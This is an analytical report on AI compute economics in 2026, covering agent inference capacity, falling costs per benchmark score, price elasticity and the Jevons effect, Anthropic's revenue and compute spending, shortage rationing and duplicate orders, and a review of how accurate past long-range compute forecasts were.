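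The longest prompts in the table represent requests from AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and send the model a growing record of their work at each step. In the DeepSeek V4 tests by Quilici and colleagues, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

Epoch AI assumed that the model reads every prompt from scratch. But most of an agent's prompt repeats the text from its previous step, and the operator can keep the KV cache for that text. Quilici and colleagues recorded real coding sessions and found that more than 95% of the input could come from the cache. For a prompt of 128,000 tokens, the rack would then process only 6,400 new ones, which takes roughly a tenth of the arithmetic needed for the full prompt. Reading the cache, rather than arithmetic, would probably become the limit. The figure of 500 million tokens a second is therefore probably several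 times too low for coding agents, as long as the caches fit in memory.

Newer chips can hold more cache in HBM. The B300 has 50% more HBM than the B200, but it held almost twice as much cache in the DeepSeek tests, 43 million tokens against 22 million, because the model's weights take up the same space on both chips. The B300 had 91% of the input cached in its HBM while serving 384 agents, compared with 73% for the B200 while serving 196, and the B200 had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory.

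### Measuring capacity to run agents

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index of how well chips run models, which accounts for operations per second, memory and links to other chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index expresses each chip's performance as a multiple of the GB300's. Multiplying the scores by the number of chips sold gives the world's total capacity.

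Output differs greatly between chip generations. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists a group of eight H100s, joined by fast links, as reading 27 terabytes a second from memory, and a GB200 rack as reading 576. Blackwell chips can also calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't. Nvidia reports that in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, a GB300 rack ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as chips from Hopper, the H100's generation. Nvidia chose a flattering comparison, but Quilici and colleagues also measured a 12-fold gain in performance per dollar from the H100 to the B300 on one model.

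This explains how the capacity to run agents could grow 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, as Li found, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. That pace will be hard to keep up. The extra growth came largely from newer chips, and a simplified example shows why it can't last without another improvement of the same size. Suppose the stock at the start consisted entirely of old chips, with a capacity of 1. After a year of 2.6-fold growth in computing power, new chips provide 1.6 of the 2.6 units. For capacity to reach 4.6, each new unit has to run 2.25 times as many agents as an old one:

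1 + 1.6 × 2.25 = 4.6

If computing power grows 2.6-fold again with the same new chips, the second year adds 4.16 units:

4.6 + 4.16 × 2.25 = 14.0

Growth is only 3.0-fold because most of the stock was already new. Rubin could keep growth higher if it improves on Blackwell by as much as Blackwell improved on Hopper.

Epoch AI's May article projected that output from a fixed model would grow 3.4-fold a year. That projection assumed a growth rate for computing power that now looks too high, but it also left out most of the benefit of better links between chips. Growth of three- to fivefold a year seems a fair estimate for the next year or two, before any gain from smaller models.

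### The falling cost of a benchmark score

The price of AI has fallen faster than hardware improvements can explain. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's researchers found the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date on five tests of mathematics, science and games.

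In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The cost fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is far faster than typical. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They also fell much faster when a score was new (75-fold a year) than two years later (4.7-fold).

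The fall in cost doesn't mean that the same chips produce 13 times as much every year. The price of an answer depends on several things:

price per answer = tokens per answer × (cost of a chip-hour / tokens per chip-hour) × mark-up

A fixed supply of chips produces more only when answers take fewer tokens or each chip-hour yields more tokens. Some of the improvement in tokens per chip-hour comes from buying newer chips, which doesn't increase the output of the old ones. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which reasoning models cost 83 times as much per token as other models until the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap one. Within two quarters they cost about half as much as the others, a faster change than any improvement in chips or programs.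 *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that companies rarely publish their real efficiency, so researchers have to infer it from prices, which works only if competition is strong.

Benchmark scores are also an incomplete measure, because a small model can match an old large one on a science test and still be worse at work that nobody has tested. Customers may also want the best model available now and not accept last year's quality as a substitute, even at a thirteenth of the price. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only tens to hundreds of millions on today's most capable models.

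Other estimates of the price fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites falls of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. The lowest estimate is from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which combined 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability and compared it with more than 21,000 list prices. It found that the price per token for equal capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Other statistical choices gave falls of between 29% and 59% a year, and even a 59% fall is less than 2.5-fold. The price did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

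Much of this gap arises because the two studies measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the price paid by a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu tracks prices across the whole market. Zhu also measures the price per token, so a model that needs fewer tokens for an answer doesn't count as cheaper. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task too and found no clear decline, but had data for only 14 of the 87 models that matter for Epoch AI's result. 13-fold looks like an upper bound on how much more output of the same quality the same chips can produce, and the true figure is probably a good deal lower.

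### The Jevons effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power cheaper and people found so many new uses for it. More efficient AI could likewise increase the use of computing power. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* gives the example of reading every scientific paper on a topic, which is worth doing only if reading each one costs very little.

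Greater efficiency can raise or lower the need for chips, depending on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises 1%. The table shows what happens when each chip produces twice as many tokens and nothing else changes. The second and third columns assume that companies can add or give up chips at a constant rent, so the token price halves. The last two columns assume a fixed number of chips.

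| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Chips needed | Token price with fixed chips | Income per chip with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 0.7-fold | 0.25-fold | 0.5-fold |
| 1 | 2-fold | unchanged | 0.5-fold | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8-fold | 1.4-fold | 0.63-fold | 1.26-fold |

With an elasticity above 1, higher efficiency makes companies want more chips. If they can't get them, each existing chip earns more.

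The strongest evidence for a Jevons effect comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that its traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. The price of a model of a given quality fell about 70% a year, yet the platform's revenue grew about 12-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is also rising, 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, although both figures include training.

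This doesn't prove that low prices caused the growth. OpenRouter was also winning customers from other sellers, and Zhang and colleagues note that its revenue grew faster than the largest developers' revenue. Newer models can also do programming work that earlier ones couldn't do at any price, and programming now makes up half of the platform's classified traffic. At list prices, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. Better models are a more likely cause of that increase than cheaper ones, because Zhu's price index had stopped falling earlier in the year.

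There is also some evidence against a strong effect. Spending slowed among the heaviest AI users in Ramp's data, who had found cheap models good enough. This suggests that their elasticity may be below 1.

H100 rents provide a rough test of demand elasticity across the market. Chips were scarce in 2026 and efficiency improved, so if elasticity were below 1 and nothing else had changed, rents should have fallen. Instead, they rose nearly 60% in a year. Better models and new uses could have caused that rise without any Jevons effect, and the data can't separate the causes. But efficiency gains have not so far reduced the number of chips that companies want, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't support forecasts that rely on efficiency to end the shortage.

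## Demand for compute at current prices

Records of AI use leave out unmet demand, so forecasters have to estimate demand at current prices from the number of tokens served, the habits of heavy users, or AI companies' revenue.

### Counting tokens

Epoch AI began its May 2026 estimate with Google, which had recently claimed to process 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products. That total very likely includes input tokens as well as output tokens. Epoch AI assumed 8 input tokens for every output token, which leaves about 130 million output tokens a second. For all providers together, it used an estimate by the research firm Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. How many of those are output tokens depends heavily on the assumed ratio. The figure is roughly 560 million a second at 8 to 1, but under 200 million at 25 to 1, which Epoch AI considers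 typical of coding agents.

Many of Google's tokens go into the AI summaries above its search results. Users don't pay for these summaries and often didn't ask for them, so their growth reflects Google's product decisions more than what customers would buy.

Epoch AI also extrapolated from heavy users to the world's programmers. There are about 30 million programmers, and 47% of those in a 2025 survey used AI daily, which gives about 14 million daily users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million output tokens per employee per day at an input-to-output ratio of 25 to 1. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens.

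| If every daily user matched | Output tokens per person per day | Total output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's average employee | 1 million | 160 million |
| Apple's allowance, spent on Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 million | 820 million |
| Apple's allowance, spent on Kimi K2.6 | 25 million | 4.1 billion |

Epoch AI rounds this to a range of 200 million to 4 billion. The top of the range is implausibly high as an estimate of demand at current prices. Few engineers will use their full allowance every day. Spending $300 a day for 250 working days a year would come to $75,000 per programmer, more than many programmers earn, and over $1 trillion for all 14 million. By comparison, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at $105 billion a year in August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

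Meta's figure is better because it counts actual use. But Meta's employees don't pay for their tokens. Many of them also aren't programmers, so the average may understate what a programmer there uses. The figure also leaves out every other profession.

### Why tenfold growth in tokens is not tenfold growth in demand

Google's token count and Exponential View's total both grew about tenfold a year. Epoch AI treats this as a sign of demand growth and compares it with supply, which it expects to grow 3.4-fold a year.

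The comparison is flawed because the totals count only tokens that chips actually produced. If the number of tokens served grew tenfold, so did the supply. Providers achieved this with smaller models, better software and a larger share of their chips on inference. The 3.4-fold figure leaves out most of these gains because it describes the output of one fixed model. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know which models produced the tokens and that many prices changed over the period.

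Falling prices also contributed to the growth in tokens served. At a constant price, demand would have grown more slowly than the number of tokens served, unless providers were turning away a rapidly growing number of customers.

### From revenue to gigawatts

Revenue avoids some of these problems, since it leaves out free use and gives more weight to expensive models. In March 2026, Patel used it to estimate how much compute Anthropic needed. The company had recently been adding up to $6 billion of annual revenue every month. Ten more months at that pace would add $60 billion. Media reports of Anthropic's profit margin implied that serving those customers would take $40 billion of compute, and a gigawatt rented for roughly $10 billion a year:

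$40 billion / $10 billion per gigawatt-year = 4 gigawatts

Anthropic had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts at the time. Patel concluded that it needed well over five by the end of the year. He expected it to reach five or six, including the capacity that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run Anthropic's models for their own customers.

Revenue grew even faster than Patel assumed. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue converted to an annual figure, was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and just over $30 billion in the spring. By 31 October it had reached $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). The company adds 13 times the last 28 days of usage fees to 12 times monthly subscriptions, so one strong month has a large effect. Actual revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year. Anthropic has warned investors that growth in its run rate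 will slow, possibly sharply.

Patel's assumed cost of serving customers, 67 cents per dollar of revenue, was far too high. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third of it, or under $3 billion, going to serving customers. Revenue in the second quarter alone was $11.6 billion, so serving customers cost at most 26 cents per dollar of revenue.

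Patel also assumed that Anthropic's compute for research and training would stay the same, an error in the opposite direction. Anthropic's total compute bill rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. The third-quarter figure is from *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Patel's figure of two thirds is fairly close to 58%, but mainly because research used the compute that customers didn't need.

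The next table shows how many gigawatts $60 billion of revenue requires on different assumptions. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, assumed that Anthropic would average 2 gigawatts of compute in 2026, run it at 60% utilization and sell half of the output at $1.75 per million tokens, for revenue of $45 billion. Parekh reports investors' estimates that a Louisiana site with 245 megawatts of usable compute could bring in $1.3 billion a month if used only for inference.

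| Assumption | Use of the compute | Revenue per gigawatt-year | Gigawatts for $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's margin in March 2026 | customers only | $15 billion | 4.0 |
| Anthropic's total bill in the third quarter, at $10 billion a gigawatt | customers and research | $17 billion | 3.5 |
| 22V Research's assumptions for 2026 | customers and research | $22.5 billion | 2.7 |
| Investors' estimates for the Louisiana site | customers only | $64 billion | 0.9 |

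Revenue is therefore a poor predictor of how much compute a laboratory will want unless its research spending is also known. That spending depends on what the laboratory expects from its next models and on what investors will finance, so it could fall even while sales keep growing.

### What a gigawatt costs to rent

Patel also assumed a price of $10 billion per gigawatt-year. Long contracts still cost about that much in October. Parekh puts the lease for the Louisiana site at roughly $200 million a month, or $9.8 billion per gigawatt-year.

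Anthropic pays far more when it needs compute quickly. In May it agreed to rent Colossus 1, an older SpaceX data centre in Memphis with 300 megawatts of capacity, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*:

$1.25 billion × 12 / 0.3 gigawatts = $50 billion per gigawatt-year

According to 许's *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, Patel was saying by August that compute was being resold to laboratories for $25 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt-year, while costing $10 billion to $15 billion to provide. At those prices, $40 billion buys only 0.8 to 1.6 gigawatts for a year.

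This makes Anthropic's capacity hard to work out from its spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the bill for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year. At $10 billion a gigawatt, that would buy almost 4 gigawatts. But Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that $5.0 billion of one quarter's spending went on expensive short-term compute. If the same amount went on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half the bill, Anthropic got 0.4 to 0.8 gigawatts from that half and 1.5 to 1.9 from the rest, for a total of roughly 2 to 2.7.

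Outside estimates for the end of 2026 are much higher. The newsletter Measured AI projects 5 gigawatts, and in August Patel still expected more than 5. These estimates could be right, because new sites have been opening quickly and Anthropic's own bill may not include the capacity that cloud companies use to sell its models. The gigawatt forecast remains unconfirmed, although the revenue forecast has come true.

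### How a shortage raises the price

A forecast of demand at current prices describes a quantity that nobody will buy if supply falls short. A simple model shows what happens instead. Suppose customers buy a quantity

Q = A × p^(−e)

Here p is the price, with today's price set to 1, and e is the price elasticity of demand. A is the quantity customers would buy at today's price. Supply S is fixed in the short run, so the price rises until Q equals S:

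p = (A / S)^(1/e)

If A grows tenfold in a year and S grows 3.4-fold, A / S rises by a factor of 2.94. The effect on the price depends on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Change in price | Quantity bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.7-fold | 3.4-fold | 29-fold |
| 1 | 2.9-fold | 3.4-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 | 1.7-fold | 3.4-fold | 5.8-fold |

Customers get 3.4 times as much compute in every case, and the forecast tenfold demand affects only what they pay for it. If elasticity is high, a small price rise makes many buyers drop out or switch to cheaper models, while if it is low, they keep buying and spend much more.

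The model can also run backwards, from prices to demand. H100 rents rose nearly 60% in the year to November. With supply growing 3.4-fold and an elasticity of 1, demand at constant prices would have grown

3.4 × 1.6 = 5.4-fold

Growth is 4.3-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.7-fold at an elasticity of 2. Tenfold growth would require an elasticity of about 2.3.

Token counts, corrected for price, lead to a similar estimate. If tokens served grew tenfold while the price of a token of given quality fell 40%, demand at a constant price grew sixfold, assuming an elasticity of 1. With the 70% annual price fall on the OpenRouter marketplace, it grew only threefold. These calculations are crude, but the evidence from 2026 fits growth of about four- to sixfold better than tenfold, and that is still faster than the growth in supply.

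### Evidence on elasticity

It is hard to measure how total demand for AI responds to price. When a company cuts the price of one model, its sales can rise, but many of the new customers come from competitors, so the increase overstates the response of the whole market. Comparing sales across years doesn't work well either, because models improve while prices change.

OpenRouter's figures suggest an upper limit of about 3 for the price elasticity of demand. Its revenue grew about 12-fold a year while prices fell 70%, so the quantity bought grew about 40-fold. The limit assumes that falling prices caused all of that growth. Better models and new customers clearly caused much of it, so the true elasticity must be a good deal lower. The slowdown in spending among Ramp's heaviest AI users suggests an elasticity below 1 for that group.

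SemiAnalysis called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)" in the spring of 2026. It argued that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rental prices could rise a long way before customers cut back. This opinion is based partly on the firm's own use of coding agents. It also relies on the average return, but elasticity depends on the least valuable uses. A company may earn ten times what it spends on its best use of AI but barely break even on its least valuable one. It will drop that use if the price rises by a tenth.

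If demand had been both inelastic and growing tenfold a year, rental prices should have risen almost ninefold, but they rose 60%. The difference could partly be because sellers don't always raise prices when they run out of capacity.

### How sellers ration compute

On-demand prices rarely change, so the first sign of a shortage is that nothing is available. By the spring of 2026, some neoclouds no longer rented out single servers, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. The few prices that could move freely went much higher. Amazon charged $14 an hour for B200s that it could take back at short notice.

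Sellers also demanded better terms. Smaller laboratories and start-ups had mostly signed contracts of one to three years, but SemiAnalysis found them committing to more than four years and paying over 20% in advance, a prepayment that had been unusual for contracts that long. Some customers divided the clusters they had rented and sublet the parts.

Long contracts make short-term rents more volatile. Suppose customers hold 80 of every 100 chips under contract, and total demand at the old price rises to 110. The contract holders keep their 80, leaving 20 chips for other customers who want 30. With an elasticity of 1, the price of those 20 rises 50%. If all 100 chips were for rent, the same shortage would raise the price by only 10%. More than 98% of CoreWeave's compute is on contracts longer than three years. Short-term rents are therefore likely to overstate how scarce compute is overall,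 and the demand growth calculated from H100 rents may be too high.

AI companies also ration their own customers' usage. Anthropic has cut usage quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. Subscribers still pay the same monthly fee, so if a quota is cut by a third, anyone who uses all of it pays 50% more per token. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic also schedules training around peak hours, so chips that serve customers during the day can be used for research at night.

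#### Smaller models or better ones?

Epoch AI expects a shortage to push ordinary users towards smaller models. Patel and the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that it could instead favour the best models because of the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to two products makes the better one cheaper relative to the other. If a good apple costs $2 and a poor one $1, a tax of $1 on each raises the prices to $3 and $2, so the good apple goes from twice the price of the poor one to 1.5 times.

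Patel applied this effect to an H100 whose rent rises from $2 to $3 an hour. The chip can produce a million tokens an hour of Anthropic's large model, Opus, or two million of the smaller Sonnet. But the cost of a million tokens then rises from $2 to $3 for Opus and from $1 to $1.50 for Sonnet. Opus still costs twice as much, and the difference has grown from $1 to $1.50. The effect depends on a cost that is the same for both products, but the cost of compute is proportional to how much each model uses.

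Patel is right that most revenue comes from the best models, but a better explanation than Patel's is that these models can do work smaller ones can't. For tasks that both can do, expensive compute is a reason to use the smaller model.

#### Who gets the scarce compute

In August 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argued that ordinary users would be priced out. As 张 reports in *知名科技博主Dwarkesh Patel：AI模型越智能、算力越值钱，普通用户将被"价格挤出"*, leading laboratories' revenue was growing tenfold a year but their compute only threefold, so they had to earn more from each chip. Anthropic had raised its profit margin on inference from 40% in mid-2025 to more than 80%.

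That increase is enough to explain the whole gap. At a 40% margin, each dollar spent on compute brings in 1 / 0.6 = $1.67 of revenue, and at 80% it brings in 1 / 0.2 = $5, three times as much. But a company can't repeat this often. Another threefold rise would need a margin of 93%, and one after that 98%. A competitor could then charge half as much and still make a large profit. Revenue growth should therefore slow towards the growth rate of compute, unless laboratories move chips from research to customers or get much more output from each chip.

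Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects those two companies to outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. He puts their share of new global capacity at about 30% in 2026 and 70% to 80% in 2028. If he is right, small AI companies and academic researchers could face a severe shortage even while total compute grows quickly.

### How duplicate orders exaggerate a shortage

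Suppliers often judge demand by their order books, which are unreliable during a shortage. A customer that needs 100 chips and expects to receive half of what it orders has a reason to order 200. It may also place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the other orders once one supplier delivers.

When all customers inflate their orders to make up for partial deliveries, a small shortage can look much larger. Suppose customers need 120 chips and suppliers can make 100. Customers receive 83% of what they order, so next time they order 120 / 0.83 = 144. They receive only 69% of that, so they order 173, and then 207. Orders are now twice production, although true demand is only 20% above it. If suppliers expand production to 120, customers get all they need and cancel their orders for the other 87.

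Something similar happened to the network equipment maker Cisco in 2000 and 2001. Parts were scarce and deliveries slow, so many customers ordered more than they needed or placed duplicate orders with competitors. Cisco's sales in the quarter to October 2000 were 66% higher than a year earlier, and it committed to buying large quantities of components. In the quarter to April 2001, sales were 30% lower than in the previous quarter, and Cisco wrote off $2.25 billion of inventory. Duplicate orders were part of the reason, but many of its customers were also internet and telecom companies that had run out of money.

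The chip shortage of 2021 and 2022 was real, but orders overstated it. The US Commerce Department found that manufacturers' typical stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021, and car makers stopped production lines. The average wait for a chip roughly doubled to more than six months. Many buyers responded by ordering extra. When sales of PCs and phones fell in 2022, they used the chips they had stocked and cut their orders. Nvidia took a charge of about $1.3 billion that summer, mainly for inventory it no longer expected to sell, and memory makers faced a glut in 2023.

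### Are AI companies ordering more than they need?

Unlike routers and memory chips, an unused hour on an H100 can't be stored, so a customer that rents too much computing time pays for the excess immediately. Duplicate orders can inflate bookings for future capacity, but not the number of tokens that customers use and pay for today.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier, and the number of its customers paying at least $100,000 grew from about 950 to more than 11,900. Some of the laboratories' spending on compute is circular, because Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and receive part of that money back as payment for compute. This makes the spending weaker evidence of demand, but it doesn't explain why thousands of other companies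 are paying for tokens.

Orders for later years are less reliable. Anthropic signed contracts for at least 14.8 gigawatts in 11 months and may not use all of that capacity, according to The Information's count, cited in 龙, *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by November the company had planned $895 billion of spending, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, and many customers have no long-term contract, so they can leave much faster than Anthropic can cancel its leases.

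Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, about a quarter of the total, depended on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or came with a right to cancel. Only $4.3 billion of that amount was due by September 2027, compared with about $45.8 billion of firmer commitments over the same year. Orders for the next year therefore look solid, and the doubtful ones are mostly for capacity that nobody has built yet.

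Lenders have also accepted some of the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of loans for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% on most of the protected debt. They would have wanted a much higher rate if they had thought the order was likely to disappear. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so this order should turn into installed chips. But investors agreed to these terms before AI shares fell in the autumn, and may offer less favorable ones next time.

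The same capacity can also appear in several order books without anyone ordering too much. A large cloud company may rent a data centre from a neocloud and then rent it to a laboratory. Both the neocloud and the cloud company report a long-term contract, so adding up announced deals counts the data centre twice, even though it has only one final customer.

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are the closest current equivalent to a duplicate order. At full delivery they cost about $3.1 billion a month, almost as much as Anthropic's average monthly spending on all compute in the third quarter. Anthropic uses them to serve customers while it waits for cheaper capacity under its long contracts. Either side can end the first agreement with 90 days' notice from January 2027, and the second from March. If the cheaper capacity arrives on time, Anthropic will have little reason to keep paying SpaceX's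 prices, and a supplier that had counted both sets of contracts as lasting demand would have built too much. If it arrives late, Anthropic will probably keep renting from SpaceX, and short-term rents will stay high.

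## How far long-range compute forecasts can be trusted

Most long-range forecasts of AI compute use one of three methods: extending a past growth rate, estimating how much compute the supply of chips, power and other inputs will allow, or taking a company's target as a guide to what it will build. Past forecasts from all three methods can now be checked against what happened.

### The 3.4-month doubling

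OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) is the best-known example of extending a trend. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI saw reasons for this growth to continue for several more years, since the hardware for the largest runs still cost only a few million dollars, but warned that past trends couldn't show how long it would last.

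Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more confident. He told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to last another five years (quoted in Carey, 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends*). The largest training run at the time, for the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had taken about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. At tenfold growth a year, the largest run in 2023 would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁸. GPT-4, released that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or one 800th as much. If the trend had continued until September 2026, the largest run would have taken more than 10³² operations, over 100,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

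OpenAI measured the trend correctly but published just as the fast growth was ending. Epoch AI later dated the slowdown to around 2018.

### Predictions that cost would end the trend

Carey worked out how long anyone could afford to follow the OpenAI trend. The largest experiment cost about $10 million, and that figure was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, even allowing for cheaper chips. A company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment could keep up for about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and a government willing to spend $200 billion could keep up for five or six years. These were upper limits, and the trend ended well before anyone reached them.

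Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At the prices Google then charged for its TPUs, a training run on the trend line would cost more than the entire US economy produces in a year by June 2026. If the price of computing halved every two years, this would happen only 11 months later. The supply of chips would run out even sooner, because by the end of 2025 one model would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years.

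Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. GPT-3, released in 2020, had already used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for that date.

They wrongly expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute. The largest training run grew about 3,000-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra. CSET's later paper, *Summary of Scaling AI*, also described demand for the largest models as slowing.

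The mistake arose partly because computing became cheaper than Lohn and Musser expected. At their prices, Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations would have cost $4.9 billion. The same operations would cost about $460 million on H100s rented at $1.40 an hour and running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. Lohn and Musser believed chipmakers had nearly exhausted the gains from using less precise numbers, but developers have since moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and begun using 4-bit.

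Their chip count was also far too high. They estimated that 35 million accelerators a year were reaching data centres, but Nvidia, the main supplier, shipped only 2.6 million data centre GPUs in 2022, according to figures cited by Epoch AI. They had warned that their estimate was probably too high and said this hardly mattered. That is true if demand grows tenfold a year, because a tenfold error in the ceiling then changes the date demand reaches it by only one year. At 2.5-fold growth, the same error changes the date by 2.5 years.

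### Spending forecasts that were too low

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what companies would spend on AI. Carey based the $20 billion limit on the research budgets of Amazon and Google, but OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone, and Patel puts Google's capital spending for the year at $180 billion. In 2018 OpenAI described the world's hardware budget of $1 trillion a year as a distant limit, but Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach that rate in 2026.

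The chip industry was too cautious as well. In 2024 TSMC forecast that demand for AI servers would grow 50% a year for five years. Epoch AI calculated that, after accounting for price increases, this meant about 35% more chips each year. With chips improving 44% a year, total computing power would grow 1.9-fold a year (1.35 × 1.44), but it has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, forecast that the total computing power of installed AI chips would grow 2.3-fold a year and that the leading laboratories' revenue would triple each year. The stock of chips tripled in 2025, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026.

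Forecasts for the next few months are much more accurate. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they spent $156.1 billion. The quarter was already half over when Epoch AI made the projection, and companies order equipment well in advance, so this result is weak evidence for the accuracy of forecasts for 2030.

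### Epoch AI's four constraints

The most detailed forecast based on bottlenecks is an August 2024 study by Epoch AI. To assess whether the largest training run could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four inputs would allow.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 gigawatts for one developer, across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
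| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | limited by delays within and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

For power, Epoch AI started from about 40 gigawatts of US data centres of all kinds. Growth of 15% a year would bring them to 90 gigawatts by 2030, and uses other than AI would need 60. The largest developer might control a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and use 80% of its share for one training run:

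30 × 0.33 × 0.8 = 8 gigawatts

The study assumed that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year, limited mainly by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Its middle estimate was that a single training run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ operations.

The data limit depends on how much text developers can find. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, and the public web has around 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as many. Training works best when the model and its data grow by the same factor, so 30 times the data supports about 30 × 30 = 900 times the compute. Images and video might triple the supply of data. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which AI models generate, because nobody knew how well it would work at this scale.

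Latency limits training because a model learns from data in batches, and each batch has to pass through all of the model's layers before the next one can start. A larger model has more layers and needs more batches, so beyond some size, training takes too long even with unlimited chips. This limit is the furthest away of the four.

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times GPT-4's, would likely be feasible by 2030. It would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents and about 6 gigawatts. The power estimate came from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by two and longer training by three:

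27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) = 5,600 megawatts

The study expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips.

### The 2024 study after two years

The main forecast is on track so far. Fourfold annual growth from the largest run of August 2024, which used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, gives 9 × 10²⁶ in September 2026, close to Astra's estimated total of 9.4 × 10²⁶. The match is partly luck, because growth was uneven. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, roughly three times the trend at that time, and the record then less than doubled in 14 months. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would require growth of about 3.5-fold a year from Astra's total.

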